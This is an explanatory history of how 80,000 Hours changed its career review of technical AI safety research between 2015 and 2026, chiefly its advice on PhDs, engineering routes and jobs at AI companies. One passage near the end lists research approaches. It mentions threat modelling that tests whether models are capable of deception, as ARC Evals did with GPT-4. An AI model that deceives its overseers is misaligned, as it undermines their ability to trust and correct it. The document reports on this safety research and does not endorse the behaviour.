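# How 80,000 Hours revised its career review of technical AI safety research, 2015 to 2026

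## What the career review is, and what the first version said in 2015

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want their work to do good. Its founders, Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill, were about to leave Oxford in 2011 and could not find advice that took that aim seriously, so they did their own research and presented it in a lecture. Several people in the audience changed their plans. The name refers to the length of a working life, at 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. The organisation considers itself part of the effective altruism community, whose members use evidence and reasoning to look for the best ways to help others. Most of its money comes from one foundation, Coefficient Giving.

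By its own count, 80,000 Hours had over 10 million website readers by early 2026 and had advised more than 7,500 people one to one. Over 3,000 people have told it that they changed their career plans significantly because of its work. It writes mainly for people aged 18 to 45 in English-speaking countries, especially the US and UK, who have real choice about what they do. Its list of high-impact career paths is aimed at unusually ambitious, high-performing people. Its younger readers are at the age when people decide whether to do a doctorate, so the wording of its advice on doctorates matters.

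A career review is an 80,000 Hours article that assesses one career path. 80,000 Hours ranks its top paths roughly by expected impact, holding constant personal fit, which is how well a particular person is likely to do in a particular job. It adds that the best openings on a lower-ranked path will often be better than most openings on a higher-ranked one. Many of the paths are hard to enter without years spent building career capital, meaning the skills, credentials and contacts that make later jobs attainable. The ranking also depends on which problems 80,000 Hours considers most pressing. According to the *80,000 Hours* entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism community's online discussion site, 80,000 Hours compares problems by importance, tractability (how much progress extra work would bring) and neglectedness (how few people already work on them). AI has topped its list of problems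 since 2016.

80,000 Hours' current review, *AI safety technical research*, covers scientific and engineering work to stop AI systems from behaving dangerously, as distinct from policy work. It opens with a short summary, pros and cons, key facts about who suits the path, a verdict ("Recommended") and a label for how thorough the investigation was ("medium-depth"). Longer sections cover why the work matters, what it involves, its downsides, the pay, how to test one's fit and how to get in. Three specialists reviewed the text before publication. The review is informed judgement based on reading and conversations with people in the field, so it may change between versions because the field has changed, or only because a new author talked to different people.

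### The versions

80,000 Hours first reviewed this path in December 2015, under the name "artificial intelligence risk research". It later published a much briefer page on the "AI safety researcher" path (the "short review"), which Todd (2021) posted to the EA Forum on 23 November 2021. A long new article (the "2023 rewrite") then replaced the short review. In its archive, 80,000 Hours dates the rewrite to June 2023 and an update to August 2024. The page as of August 2026 is that rewrite with later edits.

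The comparison uses a December 2015 summary of the first review, the EA Forum copies of the short review and the 2023 rewrite, and the live page as of August 2026. The surviving copies of the short review include some later additions, and 80,000 Hours lightly edited the rewrite for the Forum. Only the summary of the 2015 review can be found. The August 2026 site index of 80,000 Hours still lists the summary post but no longer lists the full review, which may have covered points that the summary leaves out.

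### The 2015 review

In October 2014, 80,000 Hours told readers that research into the risks of AI was taking off, and asked anyone who wondered how to contribute to get in touch. It published the career review fourteen months later. In the summary post, *How to pursue a career in research to lower the risks*, 80,000 Hours explained that it wrote the review because many of the people it coached wanted to research how to lower the risk that superintelligent machines do harmful things their creators did not intend.

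In 2015, 80,000 Hours declined to judge whether that risk deserved anyone's career. It deferred on the question to other people's work, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and an investigation by the charity evaluator GiveWell, and aimed only to give concrete guidance to people who had already decided. AI was not yet its top-ranked problem, and the review gave undecided readers no reason to prefer AI to, say, global health. By contrast, two later versions, the short review and the August 2026 text, share a line telling readers that the path may be their best way to have a social impact if they suit it.

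For its guidance, 80,000 Hours spoke to leading academics, the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, a nonprofit in Berkeley) and managers at AI companies. The summary doesn't include their names or how many there were, though the head of MIRI can be identified by position. Nearly all of them probably hired or supervised researchers, so they were better placed to describe what employers wanted in a recruit than how the field looked to someone who had tried to get in and failed.

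80,000 Hours sorted the work into strategic research, forecasting work and technical research. The summary doesn't define these, but the labels are fairly plain. Strategic research covers how governments, companies and others should act as AI advances, forecasting covers when and how advanced AI will arrive, and technical research covers how to build systems that do what their makers intend. 80,000 Hours wrote that all of it was intellectually demanding, but that different kinds called for different people, including economists, philosophers and historians as well as computer scientists and mathematicians. It did not rank the three kinds or, in the summary, recommend a particular line of technical work.

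Only the technical class matches what 80,000 Hours now means by AI safety technical research. By the time of the short review, strategy and policy had a separate career review. Some differences between the 2015 version and later ones, such as the omission of historians, probably come from this narrower scope and not from 80,000 Hours changing its mind.

The summary's only sentence on the PhD described a doctorate as "a natural next step" that could sometimes be skipped. 80,000 Hours did not explain who could skip it, and the sentence covered the whole field, so it applied to aspiring forecasters as much as to computer scientists.

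The test of personal fit was more specific. Candidates should be highly interested in the issues and motivated by them, and enjoy both philosophical questions and research in general. For technical work, they also needed a place in a top-20 PhD or master's programme in computer science or mathematics, or a realistic prospect of doing well in one. This was a test of ability more than of credentials, since someone who could do well in such a programme passed without enrolling. The summary did not mention machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, or a separate route for engineers.

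In the 2015 summary, 80,000 Hours lists industry, academia and specialised nonprofits as places to work, without ranking them. The summary contains no warning that a job at an AI company might do harm by contributing to capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful whether or not it makes them safer. In the August 2026 text, 80,000 Hours calls the risk of doing harm the most important downside of the path.

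80,000 Hours did warn in 2015 that working in the field carried some risk to the researcher's own career, because academics outside the field did not yet accept or respect it. But people who left had quite good fallback options, especially in the technology industry.

### A field short of people or short of money

The summary's first finding was that some organisations, particularly those with strong academic ties, had more trouble identifying researchers they wanted to hire than raising funds. 80,000 Hours called these organisations "talent constrained", as opposed to "funding constrained".

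The EA Forum entry *Talent vs. funding constraints* gives the example of two organisations that each have ten staff and want to grow. One has $5 million a year and has searched for a year without finding a suitable recruit. The other has less than $1 million, which barely covers its costs, and has heard from several good candidates it cannot afford to hire.

The two cases call for opposite career advice. The first organisation already has more money than it can spend, so a capable researcher helps it more by joining than by donating. The second has applicants it can't afford to hire, so it benefits more from a donation than from another applicant. A mathematically gifted graduate deciding between research and a well-paid job in finance therefore needs to know which kind of shortage the field has. Effective altruists call taking the finance job in order to donate "earning to give". 80,000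 Hours emphasised this heavily in its early years but, as the EA Forum entry records, moved away from it around 2015 in favour of direct work. 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015) appeared that November, a month before the review. The review's diagnosis of AI risk research applied this general argument about doing good to one field.

GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (August 2015) independently recorded that Elon Musk had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute to pass on to researchers. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's group at Oxford, each had an annual budget of about $1 million, so the gift equalled about five years of their combined spending. 80,000 Hours described the shortage of people as recent and warned that the field could become short of money again. Its summary did not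 name a cause, but Musk's gift is a likely one.

The organisations lacked candidates who met their standard, but they may still have had plenty of applicants, so newcomers would not necessarily find work easily. If anything, the finding supported training to that standard before applying. A strong PhD was the obvious way to do that, though 80,000 Hours did not make that connection in the summary.

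80,000 Hours later regretted using the term "talent gaps". In *Think twice before talking about talent gaps*, it accepted part of the blame for the confusion around the term and wrote that problem areas are short of specific skills and rarely of talent in general. It added a similar correction to the November 2015 article in April 2019. The problem affects the review less than the article, because the review specified that the missing people were researchers. The short review, *AI safety researcher career review*, repeated the diagnosis without the hedges, stating that talented researchers could get plenty of funding and that the field mainly needed more people able to use it.

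### The 2016 syllabus

The 2015 summary pointed readers to books and articles on why AI might be dangerous, but not to any technical research. Readers had no guide to what to study until August 2016, when *AI safety syllabus* (Leike, 2016) provided a reading list and a plan for a degree. Jan Leike, a machine learning researcher, wrote it for undergraduates in mathematics and computer science and for people moving from other disciplines, and he covered only the technical side of the field. The surviving copy has later edits, including an April 2024 note that the field has progressed substantially since, so some lines may be newer than 2016.

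Machine learning, absent from the 2015 summary, comes first on Leike's list. The list also includes statistics, deep learning, classical AI, game theory, some philosophy, and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Leike thought at the time that reinforcement learning was the most promising approach to general intelligence. His advice on degrees still leaned towards theory. He advised students to choose courses in mathematics and theoretical computer science over applied ones, write a theoretical undergraduate thesis, and ideally finish a master's with at least one paper at an international conference.

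Leike recommended a PhD more firmly than 80,000 Hours had eight months earlier. He called it "generally an excellent idea and usually a prerequisite" for a job as a researcher, because it brings a student to the forefront of a subject and teaches skills such as writing papers. He said it should be in machine learning, statistics or another AI-related discipline. Students should first gain expertise in that discipline and turn to safety only once they felt comfortable, for example in the last year or two. Leike's stated reason for this order was expertise, but it also suits a field that other academics did not yet respect, since the student leaves with a conventional qualification. The syllabus also describes Google's AI residency, a year of deep learning research for science and engineering graduates. Leike usually preferred it to a master's, but doubted that someone with offers from top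 PhD programmes should postpone them for it.

Neither Leike nor 80,000 Hours explained why "can sometimes be skipped" had become "usually a prerequisite". The wording may differ because the earlier sentence also covered strategy and forecasting, where a historian or economist might have managed without a doctorate in AI. The change may equally reflect one researcher's view of his own job market.

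For research problems Leike sent students to four agendas, without ranking them:

- *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei and colleagues
- *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, by Soares and Fallenstein
- *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, by Russell and colleagues
- *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor and colleagues

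The agendas by Soares and Fallenstein and by Taylor and colleagues came from MIRI and dealt largely with mathematical and conceptual questions about future systems. Amodei and his co-authors, several of them at Google, wrote about accidents in machine learning systems that researchers could already study experimentally. A student who followed Leike's links would have found research at both ends of what 80,000 Hours later called the spectrum from theoretical to empirical research.

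Leike also listed 19 groups where students could look for internships or PhD places. Fifteen were at universities and research institutes, including Stuart Russell's at Berkeley and Marcus Hutter's at the Australian National University. The other four were Google DeepMind, Google Brain, Facebook's laboratory FAIR and OpenAI. Leike gave no separate advice on whether to work at those four.

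## From 2017 to 2022: a PhD for researchers, a shorter route for engineers

Leike was writing for people who wanted to be researchers when he called a PhD "usually a prerequisite" in 2016. Over the next two years, 80,000 Hours published articles and interviews that treated engineers, who build and test the systems that researchers propose, as a separate case.

The first was *Machine Learning PhDs*, a June 2017 career review that 80,000 Hours credits in its archive to Richard Batty. Batty talked to several people who had done a machine learning PhD or were doing one, including research scientists at DeepMind. 80,000 Hours labelled the investigation "shallow". Batty thought machine learning was one of the best PhDs for someone with a quantitative background who wanted to do good, because safety research was short of people with the right skills and the degree was also good preparation for AI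 policy. If neither worked out, graduates could still earn well. The median machine learning engineer made $150,000 a year, though that figure included people without doctorates. Batty weighed these benefits against four to six years of low pay, the strain on students' mental health, and the risk of dropping out with little to show for it.

Batty also said that research posts in universities and companies required a PhD. For most other jobs in industry, even at firms such as Google, he thought a master's was enough and a PhD "probably isn't worth the time cost". 80,000 Hours had written in 2015 only that people could sometimes skip a PhD. But Batty was describing machine learning jobs in general, and safety teams might have hired differently.

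By March 2018 Leike worked on DeepMind's safety team and could give advice from an employer's perspective. He did so in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). Much of his advice matched his 2016 syllabus: a degree in computer science and mathematics, at least one paper, then a PhD. He also advised students to look for a supervisor with time for them, who might not be the most famous, and to meet future colleagues at the main conferences. The next step after the PhD was a job at a lab.

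Leike recommended the PhD because his team wanted to hire more people with one, or with equivalent experience, and could not find enough who were also excited about safety. He said the degree stood for a package of research skills and was itself "not actually the thing we care about". He added that people who tried to work independently early on tended not to succeed. His exceptions included Google's residency and students whom industry labs hired midway through a PhD. Research engineers did not strictly need a PhD.

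This is good evidence of what DeepMind wanted, but Leike was recruiting for one team and ended the interview by asking listeners to apply. Robert Wiblin, the interviewer and 80,000 Hours' director of research, was more cautious, saying that 80,000 Hours was often a little reluctant to recommend PhDs to people who weren't sure of the field, because a PhD is such a large commitment. Leike said a PhD took five or six years in the US, and three or four in Europe after a master's.

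Leike had once wanted to concentrate on theory, but he now thought experimental work was more valuable because fewer people had explored it and progress seemed easier. He also told listeners not to worry much about doing capabilities work while they trained. He called such concerns "overemphasized" and thought people should concentrate on career capital.

### Six weeks or six years

In November 2018, *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) made the case for skipping the PhD through interviews with two engineers who had each left one. Daniel Ziegler had studied computer science at MIT and started a machine learning PhD at Stanford. He took leave after two weeks, partly because he knew too little machine learning and partly because he had no research plan of his own that he thought would make a difference. Some months later he decided to apply to OpenAI, and asked Dario Amodei, who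 led its safety team, what to study.

The PhD might have taken Ziegler six years. Instead, he and a housemate spent about six weeks, sometimes working 12 hours a day, on a list of key papers on deep reinforcement learning, which combines trial-and-error learning with neural networks. Catherine Olsson, the other engineer, described the method in *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), a guide she wrote with the 80,000 Hours team. Ziegler and his housemate read 20 to 30 papers and rebuilt a handful of the main algorithms, spending two to ten days on each. They tested each algorithm on easy tasks, then on harder ones such as Atari games, and debugged one until it performed almost as well as OpenAI's version. OpenAI's interviewers looked for much the same skill, and Ziegler got the job.

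The comparison is a little unfair to the PhD, because six weeks got Ziegler a job as a research engineer, while six years would have trained him to lead his own research. He also started with strong programming skills and research experience in another part of computer science, could spare a couple of months to try, and was told what to read by the head of the team. Ziegler said his knowledge was still shaky at the end and that most people should expect to take longer. Olsson had left a neuroscience PhD at New York University after three years, joined OpenAI and then moved to Google Brain. She attributed much of her success to luck, because she had contacted OpenAI just when it needed software engineers.

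Two successes also do not show how often the attempt fails. Ziegler did not think many people had tried it, but he knew of a couple of good software engineers who did trials with OpenAI's safety team and found machine learning too painful to continue.

Olsson still thought most software developers could make the move if they had time to retrain. Her guide gave four criteria: a technical degree or comparable experience, the ability to pass a Google software engineering interview, an interest in AI safety and, usually, willingness to move to London or the San Francisco Bay Area. Some safety teams would hire people who met these criteria but had no machine learning experience. For other posts, she expected at least 200 hours of focused practice, or five weeks full time. *Ryan Carey on how to transition from being a software engineer* (Bye 2019) recorded similar advice from Carey, who sometimes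 coached people for 80,000 Hours. He thought someone with a couple of years at Google and an interest in AI had "a fair chance" of getting a research engineering job at a top lab.

Both engineers still saw a use for PhDs. Olsson recommended one to people who needed to work for years under an adviser with very sharp research judgement, and a year-long residency to those who could manage with less. Ziegler thought a PhD made sense for people with research questions of their own. He felt better prepared for one after working at OpenAI than he had when he started at Stanford.

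### PhDs in the short review

80,000 Hours put both routes into the short review. A bibliography on the EA Forum dates the review to October 2021, a month before Todd linked to it. The surviving English copies differ slightly from the October text, since they recommend a 2022 guide by Charlie Rogers-Smith.

A Japanese translation of *AI safety researcher career review* gives the same advice on PhDs as the English copies, and the same limits on which jobs to take at DeepMind and OpenAI. But it gives the period in which AI might transform society as "the next 30 years", where the English copies have "the next few decades". "30 years" may be the older wording. The translation also recommends Rogers-Smith's guide, though, so it can't be a copy of the 2021 text either. The advice below is what 80,000 Hours was giving by 2022, and some of it may not have been in the first published version.

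In *AI safety researcher career review*, 80,000 Hours divided technical jobs into research and engineering. The path aimed eventually to lead safety research, and it usually started with a PhD in machine learning at a good school. 80,000 Hours reasoned that academic centres and DeepMind, which had a large fraction of the best positions, were likely to require a PhD for research roles, and that the degree kept other careers open, including AI policy, applied AI and earning to give. Engineers did not need a PhD and could do a master's or train in industry instead.

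The two jobs overlapped more than this division suggested. Ziegler had estimated in 2018 that about 75% of a machine learning researcher's work was the same as an engineer's, and he thought he could move into setting research direction without changing employer. If he was right, some people could become researchers by starting as engineers. The short review similarly says that engineers from competitive technology companies might be able to train for a research position.

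80,000 Hours profiled three people on the path, none of whom had finished a PhD. Two of them, Olsson and Ziegler, fit the engineering route. The third, Chris Olah, did not even have an undergraduate degree. He had taught himself through independent machine learning research, got an internship at Google Brain, and became known for research on what happens inside neural networks. The examples made skipping the PhD look more promising than the advice did. 80,000 Hours also wrote that it had advised over 100 people on this path and that "several" already worked at leading institutions. Some of the others may still have been studying, but the figures suggest that such jobs were hard to get.

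The test of personal fit had become stricter. 80,000 Hours asked in 2015 about top-20 programmes in computer science or mathematics, and in 2017 Robert Wiblin still used a top-20 PhD as the standard in a profile of the risks from AI. In the short review, 80,000 Hours asked whether the reader had a chance of getting into a top-five graduate school in machine learning, though it added that this was not a requirement.

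80,000 Hours did not explain the change, but it did explain why it set a high bar. People in the top jobs would probably do the most valuable research, so readers should ask whether they had a reasonable chance of getting one. Growing competition may explain the change. Leike had said in 2018 that PhD applications were already extremely competitive, because students were crowding into machine learning while senior academics were leaving universities.

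In the short review, 80,000 Hours did not compare the length of a PhD with the time left before powerful AI might arrive, an objection that Leike himself raised in 2023. If that time were 30 years, as in the Japanese text, a six-year PhD would take up a fifth of it.

### Jobs at DeepMind and OpenAI

Wiblin's 2017 profile listed DeepMind and OpenAI among ten organisations that would all be "good places to work", without restricting the kind of job. By the time of the short review, 80,000 Hours was confident only about DeepMind roles in safety, ethics, policy and security, and OpenAI's policy, safety and security teams. It set no such limit for Anthropic, which it described as an AI safety and research company.

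80,000 Hours gave no reason for these limits in the short review. The most likely reason is that other teams at DeepMind and OpenAI mostly did capabilities work, but the short review doesn't discuss whether such work does harm. 80,000 Hours later cited concerns about OpenAI's safety record on its job board and still recommended only safety and security roles there. It may not have had the same concerns in 2021.

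Yet in the same review 80,000 Hours wrote that it could be useful for people who understood AI safety to join research teams that worked on other things. These people could promote concern for safety, especially if they became managers and gained influence over the organisation's priorities.

The two positions are technically compatible, because 80,000 Hours did not advise against the other roles at DeepMind and OpenAI, and a job it would not recommend to everyone might still suit someone likely to gain influence. But the advice was hard to use. Someone with an offer from a DeepMind team that built game-playing systems would have found one reason to accept, one reason to hesitate, and no guidance on how to weigh them.

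Olsson had suggested a way to choose in 2018, when Wiblin asked whether there was much value in working on capabilities at an important AI organisation while caring about safety. She said that being there and caring was "not an impact plan", but that a job outside safety could make sense for someone who wanted the experience or mentoring, or who knew what leads organisations to make safe decisions and then got into a position to shape them. Ziegler thought that safety-minded colleagues anywhere in a company helped, but that working on safety directly was significantly more valuable. 80,000 Hours kept the point about management in the short review but dropped Olsson's condition that the person have a specific plan. With that condition, the two positions are fairly compatible, because people would take a safety role by default and another role only if they had a plan for what it would achieve.

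### Research directions and what the field lacked

The short review is much less specific about research than about jobs. 80,000 Hours named the central problem, how to design powerful AI systems that do what people want, and listed places to work on it. Among these, the Alignment Research Center was developing a strategy for aligning future machine learning systems, the Center on Long-term Risk studied conflict scenarios, and Redwood Research did applied work. 80,000 Hours did not rank these programmes or explain how to choose among them. Olsson had warned in 2018 that "AI safety" covered very different kinds of work that needed different skills, and that people should decide which problem they thought mattered before they started training.

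80,000 Hours described MIRI without recommending it or warning against it, noting that it had worked on the problem since 2005 and had "an unconventional perspective and research agenda relative to the other labs". Leike had included MIRI's agendas in his 2016 syllabus, but by 2018 he said that its work probably called for something like a PhD in logic, and that he expected many future researchers in the field to work in machine learning. By recommending a machine learning PhD as the usual first step, 80,000 Hours also steered most readers towards machine learning, whether or not it meant to favour one kind of research. It did mention openings for computational neuroscientists and social scientists, and wanted more people with expertise in safety work related to China.

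The advice about what the field lacked hardly changed. Wiblin wrote in 2017 that there was a surplus of funding and a shortage of researchers. He estimated that worldwide spending on the problem was $9 million that year, up from $3 million in 2015, and that fewer than 100 people worked on it directly. Leike told him in 2018 that the gap in talent was "just so much larger" than the gap in funding, and the short review makes the same point.

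Olsson described a different shortage, of time to supervise beginners. Her team at Google Brain had plenty more it could do, but its experienced members were already spending as much time as they wanted on training others. Another capable beginner adds little to a team like that until someone is free to supervise them. The short review does not mention supervision, and 80,000 Hours did not mention it either when it updated Olsson's guide in February 2022. It wrote that the need for software engineers seemed even greater than in 2018, and that they could enter the field knowing less about AI safety than the guide had implied.

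## The 2023 rewrite: when a PhD is worth it, and where to work

A bibliography on the EA Forum dates the 2023 rewrite to 19 June and credits it to Benjamin Hilton. Hilton was a research analyst at 80,000 Hours who had worked for the UK government and done some research in economics and physics. His recording of the rewrite, *Career review* (2023), is 51 minutes long.

80,000 Hours said it based the article largely on Charlie Rogers-Smith's *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022), the guide that the short review recommended. Three specialists checked the new text: Adam Gleave, who ran the research nonprofit FAR AI; Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center and, as a note discloses, the author's brother; and Rohin Shah. Rogers-Smith had copied material from Gleave and Shah, with acknowledgement, so both were partly checking their own advice. They could catch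 mistakes but were unlikely to object to the general approach.

### Who should do a PhD

The short review divided jobs into research and engineering and recommended a PhD for research. In the rewrite, 80,000 Hours divided them in two ways, using distinctions that Rogers-Smith had adapted from Shah. The first is between empirical researchers, who experiment on existing models, and theoretical researchers, who do conceptual or mathematical work about future ones. The second is between research leads, who propose projects and set direction, and research contributors, who mostly carry projects out. The advice on PhDs now depended on which of these jobs the reader wanted.

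| Role | PhD | Test of fit |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical research lead | The default, though some contributors become leads without one | Could get into a top-10 machine learning PhD programme |
| Empirical research contributor | Usually unnecessary; an engineering job is often better preparation | Could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours |
| Theoretical researcher outside academia | Common, but not always necessary | Could have got into a top-10 PhD programme in mathematics or theoretical computer science |
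| Professor | Essential | No separate test |

80,000 Hours thought the main benefit of a PhD was probably practice at setting and carrying out your own research agenda, as a research lead does. It considered lead roles probably higher-impact in general, but thought personal fit mattered more than the choice of role. It also warned that PhDs take four to six years, can be isolating, and depend heavily on the supervisor, who is hard to judge in advance. It advised readers to consider whether the topic would be useful for safety, whether an industry job would offer better mentoring, and whether they could work alone for long periods with little feedback.

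The tests for contributors came from employers. Google DeepMind's safety team had said it would probably interview anyone who could reproduce a paper in that time and shared its interests. A hiring manager at Anthropic set a harder test, which was whether the person could, with a few weeks' work, add a complex new feature to a major machine learning library or fix a very serious bug in one. Rogers-Smith had added that Anthropic would hire someone who met this standard at once and expect them to contribute in the first week, and that the test didn't show who could reach that standard later. 80,000 Hours left that caveat out, so some readers who failed the test may have given up too early.

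80,000 Hours also shared four criteria for theorists from the Alignment Research Center, which was open to hiring people with no research background. The center looked for creativity, experience with things like proving theorems or designing algorithms, broad knowledge of mathematics and computer science, and a lot of prior thought about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to aim at what people want.

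80,000 Hours wrote that an applicant to a top-20 machine learning programme would probably need something like a first-author workshop paper and a third-author paper at a major conference. Rogers-Smith gave the same figures but noted that top-10 programmes required more. 80,000 Hours left out that note even though its main test for future leads was whether they could get into a top-10 programme, so readers could easily have underestimated what they needed. The short review had used the top five, and 80,000 Hours did not explain why it relaxed the standard.

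80,000 Hours added that applicants might well need a year or two as a research assistant to collect the publications and references. With four to six years for the PhD, that makes five to eight years, so someone who left university in 2023 and needed both would finish between 2028 and 2031.

### PhDs and timelines

That is a long time if powerful AI may arrive soon. 80,000 Hours thought it plausible that AI would transform society by the end of the 2030s, and accepted that this was some reason to start work at once. But it argued that the decision about a PhD did not depend much on timelines. Its argument closely follows *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (Lawsen, 2023), a Forum post from that March. Alex Lawsen advised people for 80,000 Hours, but he wrote the post quickly and in his own name.

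The argument rests mainly on personal fit. Because jobs differ greatly in impact and people differ greatly in which jobs suit them, 80,000 Hours expected the gain from choosing a path well to exceed the loss from a few years' delay. Lawsen had worked through an example using forecasts from the prediction website Metaculus. Its users gave a 41% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people, would arrive after January 2029, then six years away, and a 9% chance that it had in effect already arrived. Excluding that 9% raises the chance of AGI arriving after January 2029 to 41/91, or 45%. If work done after AGI is worthless, a six-year delay leaves a career with 45% of its value, so a PhD that takes six years is worthwhile only if it multiplies the person's later impact by at least about 2.2.

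A PhD might increase someone's impact enough to justify the delay if they could not otherwise become a research lead, but this seems much less likely for an engineer. The increase needed also grows quickly as timelines shorten. With a 20% chance that AGI comes after graduation, the PhD would have to multiply impact by five. So fit can outweigh delay, but how often it does depends on the timelines.

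80,000 Hours also argued that its uncertainty about timelines reduced the expected loss from delay. In Lawsen's model, this is true only if the best guess for when AGI arrives is before graduation, because uncertainty then leaves some chance that AGI comes late enough for the PhD to be useful. If the best guess is well after graduation, as the late 2030s was, uncertainty adds some chance that AGI comes before the PhD is finished. Lawsen acknowledged that a wider spread of possible dates could also put more weight on early ones.

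The most important premise, according to 80,000 Hours, was that a PhD is more than a delay, because students do research and people in any career spend their first couple of years learning the basics. With a good supervisor and topic, a student's work might be as valuable as anything they would have done elsewhere. Lawsen pointed to Collin Burns, who produced notable research in the second year of his PhD. But he conceded that students could not count on finding a topic relevant to alignment, and that it was harder to work on the most advanced models at a university, which would matter most if timelines were short.

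Finally, 80,000 Hours noted that students can drop out of a PhD if they learn that there is less time before AGI than they thought. This was realistic, since Ziegler and Olsson had both left PhDs for OpenAI. But leaving helps only if the warning comes early enough. Lawsen wrote in the comments that someone who changes their mind because AGI has arrived is too late to switch.

One commenter on Lawsen's post objected that his model valued every year of work before AGI equally. The commenter thought the AI safety community was growing by 40% or more a year, so early work went into a much smaller field. All else equal, they estimated, an extra year of work now could be worth three to ten times as much as one in ten years. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so 100 people working for one year can't replace ten people working for ten. Lawsen replied that people working just before AGI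 would know better what it looked like, and that research leads might become more valuable as the field filled with beginners who needed direction. Neither settled how large these effects were, but the commenter seems right to conclude that shortening the timeline to AGI from 25 years to 20 would change little, while a substantial chance of AGI within ten years could change a lot.

Rogers-Smith gave timelines more weight than 80,000 Hours did. He thought disagreements about PhDs were mainly about how well they taught research skills, and secondarily about timelines. In his view, PhDs "don't look good" if AGI is five years away, but timelines are less of a problem if it is 15 years away. 80,000 Hours could reach its conclusion partly because its own timelines were fairly long, with the end of the 2030s about 16 years off.

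In August 2023, two months after the rewrite, 80,000 Hours published a podcast interview in which Leike disagreed. He now co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which aimed to work out within four years how to align AI systems much smarter than people. He said a machine learning PhD had been the traditional route, but people did not need one, even to be a research scientist on his team. He told anyone thinking of starting one, "I don't know if you'll have that much time", and advised them to "just go work on the problem now".

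Leike rejected the premise that fit outweighs delay, since he gave the lack of time as a reason against a PhD for everyone, whatever their fit. He also spoke as if a PhD were time away from the problem, though later in the interview he praised alignment research at Berkeley, Stanford and Oxford. The team's deadline helps explain his view. The team hoped to be done by 2027, and a student who started a PhD that autumn would have finished between 2027 and 2029.

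In 2018, when he worked at DeepMind, Leike had recommended a PhD. He may have since come to expect advanced AI sooner, but he had also moved to OpenAI. According to Rogers-Smith, DeepMind required a PhD for research scientists in 2022, while OpenAI drew little distinction between scientists and engineers. Leike was also recruiting again, and hoped to hire at least ten people by the end of the year. His remark is strong evidence that one well-funded team did not need PhDs, but weaker evidence about how soon advanced AI would arrive.

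That month, a reader commenting on the Forum copy of *AI safety researcher career review* quoted Leike's remark and suggested that 80,000 Hours mention the opportunity cost of a PhD. The rewrite had already discussed that cost and reached the opposite conclusion.

### The best places to learn, and the risk of doing harm

80,000 Hours thought people learned empirical research best at organisations with both high-quality engineering and cutting-edge research. It named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as probably the top three. Rogers-Smith had quoted an older list from Gleave that put DeepMind, OpenAI, Google Brain and Facebook's FAIR at the top and Anthropic among the smaller, safety-focused organisations. Google had since merged Brain into DeepMind. 80,000 Hours did not explain why it left out FAIR.

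In the same passage, 80,000 Hours warned that a job at a leading AI company carried some risk of doing harm, which it elsewhere ranked as the path's most important downside. People might do capabilities work while building their skills. They might also choose safety research that made matters worse, since researchers disagreed so strongly that some thought others' strategies would increase the danger. 80,000 Hours referred readers to a separate article on working at these companies and a collection of anonymous expert opinions, and offered to discuss particular jobs.

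This was more cautious than Rogers-Smith, who had called a job at Anthropic, DeepMind, Redwood Research or OpenAI "a safe bet". Even he worried that people would spend a couple of years building skills and then never move to the most valuable work, because they could easily persuade themselves that their current work helped. 80,000 Hours had become less cautious in another respect, dropping the short review's restriction to safety and similar roles at DeepMind and OpenAI. It kept only a note that neither company was mainly focused on safety and a description of their safety teams. The change was probably deliberate, because Hilton later wrote on the Forum that a job at one of these companies, even outside safety, could be the best next step for some readers.

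He was replying to Remmelt, a Forum user who thought even the safety jobs did harm. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, Remmelt (2024) argued that safety researchers could not catch up with the growing complexity of the systems their colleagues were building. Remmelt also argued that safety work was entangled with capabilities work, because alignment techniques helped companies turn models into products, and research on dangerous capabilities could give others ideas for building them.

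Hilton answered that 80,000 Hours disagreed, and referred Remmelt to the separate article. In another comment, he responded to a comparison of AI companies with oil companies or the Manhattan Project. He thought greenhouse gases and nuclear weapons were harmful on the whole, but that this was unclear for advances in AI capabilities, though some were plainly harmful. He saw a good chance that a careful, leading AI project could greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe, which he said people should weigh against the chance that such a company would be among the most harmful in the world. He was more doubtful that employees could push a company towards safe decisions, which had been the short review's main reason for taking a job outside safety.

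None of this answers Remmelt's point about commercialisation. Leike came closer in the 80,000 Hours interview. He admitted that some of the biggest successes in alignment would also make models more useful, and called this "real and unavoidable". But he argued that so many people worked on capabilities that one more made little difference, while one more person in alignment made a large difference. This is a reasonable case for joining a safety team. It is a weaker defence of capabilities jobs, which Leike also recommended as training, because it works only if people later switch to alignment, and Rogers-Smith doubted that all of them would.

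### Approaches to research, and a shortage of managers

In the rewrite, 80,000 Hours went beyond listing organisations and described several approaches it found exciting:

- Learning from human feedback at scale means training systems on people's judgements even when the tasks become hard to judge, for example by having two AI systems debate each other.
- Threat modelling tests whether models have dangerous capabilities, such as deception, and whether they would cause harm in practice. ARC Evals had tested GPT-4 in this way.
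- Interpretability researchers try to explain in human terms why a system does what it does. One team had studied how the game-playing program AlphaZero learns chess.
- Other work against misuse includes training models so that people cannot easily use them for dangerous purposes.
- Robustness research aims to keep a neural network's behaviour stable when it meets unfamiliar inputs.
- Cooperative AI deals with systems that seem safe individually but produce bad results when they interact with each other or with society.
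- Unified safety plans combine several techniques into one proposal for building advanced AI safely.

80,000 Hours did not rank these. It explained that people in the field strongly disagreed about what would work. It told readers not to dismiss other people's research after a quick skim, and to be uncertain about their own agenda too. Rogers-Smith had also declined to say which kind of research was most valuable, and had advised people to choose between empirical and theoretical work by fit. 80,000 Hours noted that theory offered fewer jobs, especially for contributors, and suggested that some people start by leading empirical research and move to theory later. It listed MIRI among the theoretical groups and no longer called MIRI's agenda unconventional.

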